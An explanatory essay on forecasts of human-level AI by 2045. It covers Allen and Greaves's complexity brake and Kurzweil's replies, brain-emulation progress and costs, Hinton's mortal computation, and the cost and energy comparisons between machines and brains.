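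1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. They won't understand the brain in detail by 2045. Neuroscience has barely begun to explain thought, its progress is irregular, and every advance reveals more to explain.
4. They won't duplicate a brain by 2045, because even a good scan is useless without knowing how the parts behave.
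5. They won't create an equivalent from scratch by 2045, because AI research is far from that goal and isn't speeding up reliably.

If all five are true, human-level AI won't arrive by 2045. Kurzweil agrees with the first, so the dispute is mostly about the last three.

The complexity brake is part of the case for the third and fifth steps. In the central passage, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves contrast the brain with a computer chip, which has billions of identical transistors in regular rows. They write that evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually, and that the closer researchers look, the more variation they find. Kling, an economist, thinks the same thing happens in cancer research and macroeconomics.

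Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer, compared neuroscience to astronomy in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015). As spacecraft improved, astronomers discovered that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought. Neuroscientists have likewise found that a neuron is vastly more complex than a transistor. Loeb expected engineers to build better artificial neurons eventually, but by then researchers would be studying many subtler details.

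One weakness of the comparison is that discovering distant galaxies didn't move the Moon further away. Similarly, if intelligence depends on only some of the brain's features, new details about the rest don't make intelligence harder to build. Loeb could answer that nobody knows in advance which features matter. But he accepted that large networks of simple, 1950s-style neurons would probably make whole professions obsolete, so he didn't think useful AI had to wait for neuroscience.

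Novella suggested on Skepticblog that such a brake applies to problems that get harder as work on them advances. The last tenth of the human genome was about as hard to read as the first, so faster machines soon finished it. For other problems, each 1% of progress might be ten times as hard as the one before, which could cancel out exponential improvements in the tools.

His example of the second kind was speech recognition, which in 2010 seemed to be improving more and more slowly. But neural networks soon made it much more accurate, and in 2016 Microsoft reported that its system made about as few errors as professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. The slowdown was real, but it came from the methods of the time. Neuroscience may have a similar breakthrough, but one success in engineering isn't strong evidence that it will.

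Neither side has a good way to measure how far neuroscience has to go. AI Impacts finds too little support in Allen's essay to judge whether progress is too slow, and would like comparable measures of past achievements. Myers had made almost the same complaint about Kurzweil, who never said how much of the brain researchers already understood or how much they needed to understand, though an exponential curve can't give a date without both.

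### How much of the brain is repetition?

Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves in the same magazine. He argued that if every circuit in the brain were unique, the brain's design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. He concluded that most of the brain must come from repeating a limited number of patterns.

He had given Myers two examples the year before. The cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, has a module of four types of neuron that he said repeats about ten billion times. The cortex has a more complicated module for recognising patterns, which he said repeats about a billion times. He admitted that the connections between modules also contain information, but thought these were highly repetitive too.

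Myers agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad layers, but said that each pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell there, is unique, and that a brain with identical ones wouldn't work. Novella made a similar point about the connections between neurons. Neurons in the primary visual cortex form a grid that corresponds to the field of view, which makes that area unusually easy to study. Nobody has found such a simple map in the areas that handle abstract thought, or knows how a pattern of connections represents a word and everything a person associates with it.

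Some evidence suggests that all parts of the cortex learn by a common method. Around 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use it to see. But researchers don't agree on what the common computation might be. The MIT talk abstract *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* adds that there is little evidence that uniform systems can handle abstract and symbolic tasks such as language.

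Myers also wrote that the genome doesn't specify the differences between individual pyramidal neurons, which helps Kurzweil's argument. Those differences must then come from chance, growth conditions or learning, and engineers could try to reproduce the process without designing each difference by hand. Training a neural network does this on a smaller scale by starting with similar units and giving each one different weights.

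Repetition would help much less in copying one particular brain. The copy would need the differences as well as the repeated pattern, because the differences include what that person has learned.

### Can engineers build intelligence without a science of the brain?

AI's progress since 2011 is a direct test of Allen and Greaves's fifth step. Today's language models descend from the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating text. Its designers used some old ideas from biology, particularly the artificial neuron, which dates from the 1940s. They didn't have a detailed theory of how the brain produces language, and nobody has one now.

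These models became good at mathematics and programming anyway. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Two months later, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main programming contest for universities, while the best human team solved eleven.

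AI has produced new results as well as solving contest problems with known answers. In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and an automatic test keeps the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs. Later systems have also become much better at unfamiliar problems, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 showed.

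This is strong evidence against the claim that AI must wait for a detailed science of the brain. Allen and Greaves needed to rule out every way of developing the right software, and engineers have made a lot of progress building it from scratch. Their argument could therefore fail even if its third and fourth steps are both correct.

Kurzweil was also wrong about how engineers would reach human levels of intelligence, though his forecast has done better than his reasons for it. He wrote for Edge that they would get there by integrating what they learned from reverse engineering hundreds of brain regions. Reverse engineering has so far contributed much less than he expected, while training on enormous amounts of text has contributed far more.

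The test doesn't refute the whole argument. Computers can check a program or a formal proof automatically, which makes it easier to train models on these tasks than on managing a project or caring for a patient. The models also learned from text that people wrote, so they relied on the products of human brains, though not on brain science. Zador and colleagues may also be right that engineers need to know more about the brain to fix the models' remaining weaknesses, such as difficulty learning a job over many months.

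AI may even have a complexity brake of its own. Researchers can read every weight in a language model, but they can explain only some of what it does. They have still built better models, because training requires a way to measure errors but not a full explanation of the result. Evolution likewise produced brains without anyone understanding how they worked.

### Ray's objection to copying people

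Thomas Ray, a biologist who created digital worlds in which programs copy themselves and evolve, objected to modelling machine intelligence on ours. In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, he used "Turing Fallacy" to mean the assumption that intelligent machines will be like people. He compared it to early cinema, when directors filmed stage plays because they didn't yet understand what else film could do.

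Ray also imagined a world of metal robots that have never encountered carbon-based life. One robot brings in a flask of water, methane, ammonia and hydrogen and asks the engineers whether they could make a computer from it. They might suggest tiny molecular switches, but they would never think of neurons, let alone a body with a stomach and a circulatory system to support them. He thinks people are equally unable to foresee what form intelligence would naturally take in a computer.

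Part of Ray's case is that the brain is a chemical organ. Some signals cross a single synapse, while hormones travel through the blood and nitric oxide, a gas, spreads through the surrounding tissue. Ray concludes that a metal copy couldn't possibly work in the same way. This seems too strong, because a computer can calculate where nitric oxide spreads and what it changes without containing any. But he is right that someone would first have to find out which chemical effects matter, so copying a brain would still require understanding it.

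Ray distinguished between matching the brain's computing power, performing as well as a brain and thinking in the same way. He accepted that machines would match its computing power, but doubted that software would keep up, because software complexity doesn't grow with Moore's law. The largest programs of the time had tens of millions of lines of code, and he thought it unlikely that people could manage programs with hundreds of millions or billions.

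By 2015, Google's engineers were maintaining about 2 billion lines of code in one shared collection, though these made up many separate programs. More importantly, AI developers stopped trying to write intelligence line by line. Ray had hoped that digital evolution would avoid the problem, but he reported that the evolving programs of his day contained at most several thousand bits of genetic information. Training has worked on a far larger scale, and the weights of Qwen 3 32B contain about 500 billion bits.

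Ray's prediction that digital intelligence would be unlike ours was half right. Language models work very differently from brains, but they can sound human because they learned from human writing. In five-minute Turing tests at the University of California, San Diego, in 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character.

This does little to weaken the prediction that most intelligence will be non-biological, because an alien kind of machine intelligence would still count. Ray thought Kurzweil would probably be content with any route to it. Ray's objection matters more for plans to move human minds into computers.

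### From wiring diagrams to working brains

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to do what Ray thought impossible. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) defines it as building a computer model that matches a brain's internal workings at a chosen level of detail. Researchers must record the brain's activity, map its structure, then run the model and connect it to a body.

A complete map of a nervous system's connections is called a connectome. The table shows how far mapping has progressed.

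| Animal | Neurons in the nervous system or brain | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Nearly the whole nervous system, in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 | A whole adult brain, with over 50 million synapses, in 2024 |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, in 2025 |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, in 2024 |

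The next major target is the mouse. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five of those years, producing 500 petabytes of images at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Checking the computer's tracing of each neuron by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion.

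New methods could reduce this to about $100 million and five years. One method swells the tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that cheaper light microscopes can see the connections. Another labels neurons with different combinations of proteins, which show up as colours and make the cells easier to tell apart. Google's PATHFINDER software can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. A mouse brain is roughly half a cubic centimetre, so checking it all in five years would take about 170 such systems running continuously.

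At the same cost per neuron, a human connectome would cost about $120 billion, or more than $250 billion if the cost depends on volume instead. Either would be very expensive for one brain, but the cost per neuron has already fallen far below the estimated $16,500 for the original roundworm map.

We can apply Kurzweil's own method to these figures. Between 1986 and 2024, the largest complete connectome of an adult animal grew from 302 neurons to about 139,000, doubling every 4.3 years. At that rate, researchers would map a human brain in about 2107. But if they map a mouse brain by 2031 and continue at that faster pace, they would map a human brain in about 2039. With so few data points, the method can't show whether this will happen before or after 2045.

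### Why a map isn't enough

Even a perfect connectome wouldn't be a working brain. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, Allen and Greaves compare it with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy. They write that simulating the bird's flight also requires knowing how all the parts work together.

Kurzweil agrees, and replied in a passage quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* that he never proposed to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. He wanted to learn how types of neurons work and how modules connect, and then use the brain's methods in AI. The economist Robin Hanson, who runs the blog, is more hopeful about emulation. He thinks it should need far less than quantum-level detail, because the brain is a robust system for processing signals.

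Research on the roundworm supports Allen and Greaves. Researchers have had the animal's wiring diagram for forty years and have built models that reproduce particular behaviours, but they still don't have a complete working copy of it. The diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that most connectomes still lack detailed information about the molecules in each cell.

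Research on the fruit fly is more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain from its connectome, giving every neuron the same simple electrical properties and estimating the strength of each connection from the number of synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which neurons would make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions they tested. For at least some behaviour, then, the wiring matters more than the differences between individual cells.

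The company Eon Systems says it has gone further by connecting a fly-brain emulation to a simulated body, which then performed several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the emulation has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The brain code Eon released is based on Shiu's model, but the company had not released the new part that connects the brain to the body, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the copied wiring and how much from the software that turns the brain's signals into movement. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, far sooner than the new methods are likely to produce a complete map of one.

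Larger simulations already exist, but they aren't copies of individual brains. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex that runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections, so it represents a typical mouse cortex and doesn't contain what any one mouse had learned. Researchers could use it to study how a seizure spreads.

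Measurement now seems to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. No method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Electron microscopy generally needs preserved tissue, so it can't follow a living brain as it changes. A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick proposes judging a model by how much biological data constrains it instead of by how many neurons it simulates, as The Brighter Side of News reports in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. Zhang and colleagues expect models of individual people to combine detailed maps of small samples with statistics about cell types and scans of the whole brain.

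Expectations for a full human emulation vary widely. A writer who thought the idea absurd in 2023 later forecast in Asimov Press that one will probably run within the next few decades. Some current projects aim for something less exact. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported that Stanford scientists plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on it, although doubts remain about whether this is feasible or would be useful. Such a model could learn to predict a brain's activity without copying its synapses.

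## What advantages do machines have over brains?

Developers can copy everything a language model has learned, sometimes in seconds, which nobody can do with a brain. They can run thousands of copies of a trained model, combine what the copies learn and restore the model if its hardware fails. The ability to be copied is probably machines' greatest advantage. Machines also send signals more than a million times faster than neurons and can be much larger than a brain, though the practical gains are smaller than those differences suggest.

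### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues that the same property makes brains efficient and prevents anyone from copying them. He set out the idea in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) and has developed it in lectures since.

A digital chip reads any voltage above a certain level as 1 and any voltage below a lower level as 0. Two chips can therefore give the same answer even if their transistors differ slightly. This requires precise manufacturing and voltages high enough to drown out random noise, but it lets the same weights work on every chip of the same type. Hinton calls this knowledge immortal. In the abstract for his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, he points out that a model can survive the total destruction of its hardware if its weights are stored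 somewhere else.

An analogue computer represents numbers as physical quantities. If we apply a voltage to a component, the current through it equals the voltage multiplied by the component's conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. The device therefore multiplies and adds without handling individual bits. A digital circuit needs roughly 256 (16 × 16) one-bit operations to multiply two 16-bit numbers.

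The drawback is that no two analogue components behave exactly alike. If one passes 20% more current than its designers intended, a learning process can settle on a lower setting for it without anyone measuring the fault. But that setting would be wrong in another device whose component worked normally. Hinton calls computation tied to one device in this way mortal computation, and Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes his explanation that it "dies with the hardware".

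No two brains have the same neurons or connections. Evolution didn't have to make them identical, which saves energy and materials but means that one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another person's brain. People have to pass on knowledge through language and demonstration, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023).

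Engineers have built a small device with the same limitation. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. He tested every design on the real chip, and after about 4,100 generations he had a circuit that seemed to work perfectly. It needed only 32 cells. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he froze them. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The circuit worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip, although about 100 more generations restored it.

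Hinton hoped that mortal computers would make AI much cheaper to run. They would need a new way to learn. The standard method, backpropagation, calculates how each weight affects the final error, which requires an accurate model of the hardware. In his forward-forward algorithm, each layer of a network adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. The algorithm worked about as well as backpropagation on handwritten digits but somewhat worse on small photographs. By 2023 Hinton had concluded that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware, and that digital computers are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge.

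### Do machines have to choose?

Machines can partly avoid Hinton's trade-off between saving energy and being able to copy weights. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, argue that giving up copying would save a lot of energy, mainly by cutting the movement of data to and from separate memory. But a chip can avoid much of that movement and still run copied weights. In a discussion of Hinton's talk, a blogger called the gears to ascension (2023, *Hinton*) argued that the benefits Hinton wants require computing in memory but not giving up copying. IBM's NorthPole chip already works in roughly this way, but it is digital and can run the same weights as any other NorthPole.

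Analogue chips can also run copied weights, though less accurately. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated chips that store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell. The accuracy of Microsoft's language model Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0% on the simulated chips, because the cells' conductance drifts and the chips measure their outputs only coarsely.

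They recovered most of the loss by rewriting the calculation so that no single value was much larger than the rest. For example, if two outputs are 8 and 0, the chip can instead compute their sum and difference, each divided by the square root of 2. Both are then about 5.7, so the chip can measure them on a smaller, finer scale. A digital circuit can then turn them back into 8 and 0. With this and related changes, Phi-4 reached 72.2% without retraining. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that such chips could be 40 to 140 times as efficient as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, if the whole model fits in the chips' memory.

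These results come from simulations, and parts of each model still have to run digitally. Small errors can also build up when a language model writes one token at a time, because each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends models that draft a whole passage and revise it repeatedly.

One compromise is to tie only part of a model's knowledge to a particular chip, so that only that part is lost when the chip fails. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, keep a model's original weights fixed on the analogue chip and train a small set of extra weights to suit both the task and the chip's faults. Each chip would need its own extra weights, but all the chips could start with the same general knowledge.

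Machines can also pass on skills without copying weights. In distillation, one network learns to imitate another's outputs, and the two can have completely different designs. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture he gave that January, explains why this can work better than ordinary teaching. A language model assigns a probability to each of perhaps 32,000 possible next tokens, and a student model can learn from all of them, not just the right answer. The probabilities of wrong answers are informative too, since a network that recognises a BMW will rate "garbage truck" as more likely than "carrot".

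Written examples alone can be enough to pass skills from one model to another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples that its R1 model had helped to produce. One with 32 billion weights then solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult school mathematics contest. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. An analogue machine could presumably learn from text in this way too. Teaching people is slow partly because they take in words slowly, so a machine that could read faster could presumably learn much faster than a person.

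It is less clear whether anyone could copy a mortal computer exactly. Kleiner reads Hinton's idea in two ways. Mortal computation might be ordinary computation in hardware whose details nobody fully knows, in which case someone with good enough measurements could reproduce it. Or it might depend on physical behaviour that no ordinary program can capture. Thompson's circuit does not seem to require the second reading. The gears to ascension suggests scanning a trained chip, making an imperfect copy and then correcting the differences by distillation.

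### A thousand copies and a thousand people

Digital copies of a neural network can learn from different data and then average the changes to their weights. If three copies would change a particular weight by +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, they all change it by the average, +0.1. Each copy then benefits from data that only the others have seen.

To see how much faster this is than talking, suppose 1,000 people each study a different subject and then give the others a one-hour talk about it. Listening to the other 999 talks would take each person about 25 working weeks. At the ten bits a second that Olin-Ammentorp cites for speech, each talk would contain 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes.

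Suppose 1,000 copies of Qwen 3 32B each train on different data. Each copy's proposed changes to the weights take up 64 gigabytes, as much as the weights themselves. To average these changes efficiently, each copy handles a thousandth of the weights. It collects the other copies' changes to that share, averages them with its own and sends the result to the other copies. Each copy sends and receives about 128 gigabytes, which takes 2.6 seconds over a connection of 400 gigabits a second.

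| | 1,000 people | 1,000 copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| What each one shares | A one-hour talk | A proposed change to every weight |
| Amount of information | 4.5 kilobytes | 64 gigabytes |
| Time to share everything once | 999 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| Time for 10,000 rounds | Not needed | 7 hours |
| Result | Each person remembers some of each talk | All copies have the same updated weights |

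The people need about 1.4 million times as long as the machines take for a single round. This fits Hinton's claim in Bristol that digital copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". But copies have to exchange updates many times to learn a subject, because each round changes the weights only slightly. Exchanging data for 10,000 rounds would take them about seven hours, and the people would still need about 140 times as long.

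Counting bits also exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge. In 2017, researchers from Tsinghua University, Stanford and Nvidia found that they could compress the updates by 270 to 600 times without making the trained networks less accurate. People can convey a lot in very few bits because the listener already knows so much. "Boil the water first", for example, can prevent an epidemic. A thousand people also rarely all need to know the same things, since they can specialise and look up the rest in books.

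Averaging works only if the copies start with the same weights and don't drift too far apart. Suppose one network uses its first unit to detect vertical lines and its second to detect horizontal ones, while another network does the reverse. Each works well, but averaging them would produce two units that can't tell the directions apart. Extra copies also bring diminishing returns. Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2018 that beyond a certain amount of data per round, adding more hardly speeds up learning.

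Companies already pool updates this way, but mainly during training. For much of the training of its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, Meta ran 128 copies across 16,384 chips. If one copy discovers something useful while helping a customer after release, the others don't learn it unless the company stores it where they can read it or trains the model again.

### Speed and size

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists many other ways a mind running on a computer could outdo a human one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar list in *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of these advantages were hypothetical then, but we can now measure several.

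Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about 2 billion cycles a second. Signals travel along the fastest nerve fibres at about 120 metres a second, compared with 200 million in optical fibre. If two parts of a system have to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, they can be no more than 60 centimetres apart in a brain, but up to 1,000 kilometres apart in a computer network.

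Machines' lead over people in thinking speed is much smaller than their ten-million-fold lead in clock speed. In November 2024 the chip company Cerebras ran the largest Llama 3.1 model at 969 tokens a second, about 145 times the speed of human speech. The lead is smaller because the model performs hundreds of billions of operations for each token and normally can't start a token until it has finished the previous one. Models that write long chains of reasoning before answering also lose some of this lead.

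Even a modest lead can matter, since Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster would gain more than a month every year. But extra processors can't always provide more speed. He cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from using *n* processors when a fraction *f* of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 95% of a job can run in parallel, 1,000 processors finish it only about 20 times as fast as one. The remaining 5% might be a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Extra processors are more useful for doing a larger job in the same time, such as exploring many possible solutions at once. More computing power doesn't help much when a project has to wait for a clinical trial to finish or a building to be built.

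Machines can also grow larger than brains, because the skull limits a brain's size, while engineers can keep connecting more chips. The 16,384 chips that Meta used had a total of about 1,300 terabytes of fast memory, more than twice Olin-Ammentorp's highest estimate for the brain's synapses. However, the finished model's weights take up only about 0.8 terabytes. Most of the memory held duplicates and temporary results, so a machine can be larger than a brain without having learned as much.

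### Memory and backup

Stored weights don't fade, and a computer can check a backup for errors bit by bit. Over 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. The system still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because it regularly saved its weights and could restart from the last saved version, which a brain can't do after a serious stroke.

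This reliability doesn't extend to everything a language model seems to remember. The model usually reconstructs facts from its weights instead of looking them up, and it can state false ones with complete confidence. Hinton compares this with John Dean's Watergate testimony. Dean sincerely described White House meetings in detail, but recordings later showed many of the details were wrong. Machines can at least combine this kind of memory with a database that returns the exact text.

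Sotala also describes avoiding fatigue by replacing a tired digital mind with a backup saved when it was rested. Chatbots already do something similar when each conversation starts from the same weights. Earlier conversations don't tire the model, but it doesn't learn from them either.

### Editing

Engineers can change a model directly, while a person usually has to practise or study to learn something new. In 2022 researchers from MIT and Northeastern University altered a few of a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then answered related questions as if this were true. But researchers later found that after many such edits, a model forgets earlier ones and eventually its other abilities are damaged too.

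Machines are better than brains at sharing whole skills. In 2021 Microsoft researchers adapted GPT-3 to new tasks by training a small set of additional weights. The file for each task was about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. Anyone with the original model could add the new skill by loading the file. The file would be useless with a different model, much as one brain's synapse strengths would be useless in another.

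Sotala also expected digital minds to improve their own algorithms. He cited a production-planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. People found those algorithms, however, and Sotala warned that a mind may be much harder to improve if nobody understands how its parts produce intelligent behaviour. This is a serious limit for today's models, which researchers only partly understand.

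### Many copies and the same mistakes

Raising and educating a worker takes two or three decades, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for the first 18 years in the United States. A copy of a trained model needs only hardware to run on, and with batching it can serve hundreds of people at once.

But a thousand copies don't provide a thousand independent opinions. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 equally accurate copies all make the same mistakes, their vote will be right only 60% of the time.

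Real copies fall between these extremes, because language models choose their words partly at random. In 2022 researchers at Google had a model answer each school mathematics problem 40 times and took the most common answer. Its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. But voting can't correct an error that most attempts share, and even different models share many errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

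Shared faults can also cause many systems to fail at once. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A flaw in a widely used AI model could affect just as many systems, and an attacker who found a way to manipulate one copy could probably manipulate them all. Companies could reduce this risk by using several different models, but they couldn't average those models' weights, so the models would have to be trained on one another's outputs.

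## Would biology's remaining advantages prevent a mostly non-biological Singularity?

People still learn a job from little experience and keep getting better at it, their bodies heal, and their brains probably compute more per joule than chips do. These advantages can stop machines from doing most of the world's thinking only if lacking them makes machines too expensive or too scarce, or makes them improve too slowly.

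Shortages of chips and power now seem to protect human work more than the brain's efficiency does. They could delay a mostly non-biological world for years, perhaps beyond 2045, but neither shortage looks permanent.

### When does an efficiency lead matter?

Employers pay for work in dollars, not joules. A machine will usually take over a task when its energy, hardware and supervision cost less than paying a person to do the task equally well:

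machine cost per hour of human work = (electricity + hardware) ÷ *n* + supervision

Electricity and hardware are hourly costs here, and *n* is the number of people whose work the machine can do at once.

A machine that draws 10 kilowatts uses as much power as 500 human brains. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $1 an hour, far less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The machine would have to draw 300 kilowatts, as much as 15,000 brains, for its electricity alone to cost $30 an hour.

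Hardware costs much more. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. In October 2026, one chip rented for $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon charged $55.04 an hour for an eight-chip server without a long-term commitment, according to IntuitionLabs, which compares rental prices.

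Buying a server can be cheaper for a company that keeps it busy. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, mentions a single offer of 3.4 million yuan (nearly half a million dollars). Over six years of continuous use, that is about $9 an hour before interest, repairs and staff.

The table shows the cost of replacing an hour of one person's work, before supervision. The rental prices already include electricity.

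| How the company pays | Machine does one person's work | Ten people's work | A hundred people's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity only | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Buys the server and pays for electricity | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Rents at the transaction price | $22 | $2.20 | $0.22 |
| Rents at the median advertised price | $28 | $2.80 | $0.28 |
| Rents from Amazon on demand | $55 | $5.50 | $0.55 |

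If the machine does only one person's work, including the cost of hardware makes it more expensive than a human for many jobs. At any of the rental prices, the server costs more than a worker who costs $20 an hour but less than an engineer who costs $150. If it does ten people's work, it is cheaper than almost any worker in a rich country. AI servers usually handle many requests at once, so the columns on the right are more realistic for office work.

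People's advantage in learning mainly affects the cost of supervision. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine does the same work for $2.80. If someone on the same pay spends 12 minutes checking each hour's output, the machine's work costs $8.80 an hour in total. The machine costs more than the worker only if checking takes more than about 54 minutes. A new employee usually needs less checking each month, while a model with fixed weights may need as much after a year as on its first day. People therefore keep an advantage where mistakes are costly and finding them takes almost as long as doing the work.

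METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the budget at which people start to outperform AI agents in one kind of AI research. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then let AI agents work on the problem alone. An agent can achieve more than a person on the same small budget, but the person does better once the budget passes a threshold of between $0 and about $3,000, depending on the agent's model.

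According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best models made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and people had put in work worth about $250,000 over the whole project. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because METR's setup was wasteful. METR didn't test the newest models or people working with AI.

More capable AI agents won't automatically be cheaper than people. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the cost of running agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can finish, they become less competitive even as their abilities improve.

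Chip rents have also been rising, which favours human workers over machines. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for H100 chips rose 35% during 2026 and rents for the newer H200 rose 160%. When chips are scarce, their owners rent them to whoever can earn the most from them, so people can keep low-paid work that a machine could do.

### How much power would a machine majority need?

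Eight billion brains at 20 watts each draw 160 gigawatts. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reports that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Those that mainly run AI used 155 terawatt-hours, an average of about 18 gigawatts.

These figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is an average of 108 gigawatts, including 53 for AI. If both kept growing at the same rates after 2030, data centres would draw more power than all human brains by about 2033, and AI data centres alone would by about 2035.

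Machines may get more or less useful thought than brains out of each joule, so equal power doesn't mean equal thinking. The table shows machines' share of total thinking at different efficiencies, and the power they would need to match all human brains. The 2030 share assumes machines have the stated efficiency that year.

| Thinking per joule, compared with a brain | Machine share in 2025 (18 GW) | Machine share in 2030 (53 GW) | Power needed to match all brains | Compared with the world's electricity in 2025 |
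|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth | 0.01% | 0.03% | 160,000 GW | 44 times |
| A hundredth | 0.1% | 0.3% | 16,000 GW | 4.4 times |
| A tenth | 1% | 3% | 1,600 GW | 44% |
| Equal | 10% | 25% | 160 GW | 4.4% |
| Ten times | 53% | 77% | 16 GW | 0.4% |

The last row roughly matches the energy per word of a small language model on a busy server. Applying that measure to all thinking would mean machines were already in the majority in 2025, which seems wrong because brains do much more than produce words and AI data centres spend part of their energy on training. Sharma's comparison of operations per joule puts brains 30 to 3,000 times ahead, which points to the upper rows. But it probably understates machines' efficiency, since they seem to need fewer operations for many tasks.

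Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that energy will prevent superintelligence. They expect such a system to be far less efficient than a brain and to have to outdo a large population, not just one person. This argument could be powerful, since the 160,000 gigawatts in the first row is about eight times all the energy humanity uses.

However, their argument is about present-day chips and assumes the efficiency gap stays large. *Energetics of the brain and AI* also warns that an AI designed from scratch may need a very different amount of energy than a brain does, because it can work with higher-level concepts without reproducing billions of neural signals. Language models have since provided good evidence for this.

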